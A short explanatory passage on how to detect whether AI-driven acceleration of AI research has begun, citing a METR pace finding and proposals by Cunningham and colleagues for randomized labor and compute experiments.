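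A faster pace alone would not show that such a loop had started. The near-doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic could be a one-time gain from better tools, more chips or rivals' methods, followed by steady progress at the new rate. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep increasing without matching growth in staff and chips. This was harder to tell in 2026 because companies were rapidly adding chips.

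An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might get much better at optimizing algorithms, and so at improving itself, while improving more slowly at work that is hard to score. Outsiders who watched only programming and mathematics benchmarks would then overestimate AI's progress in other areas.

To reduce the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare how much progress each team makes. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
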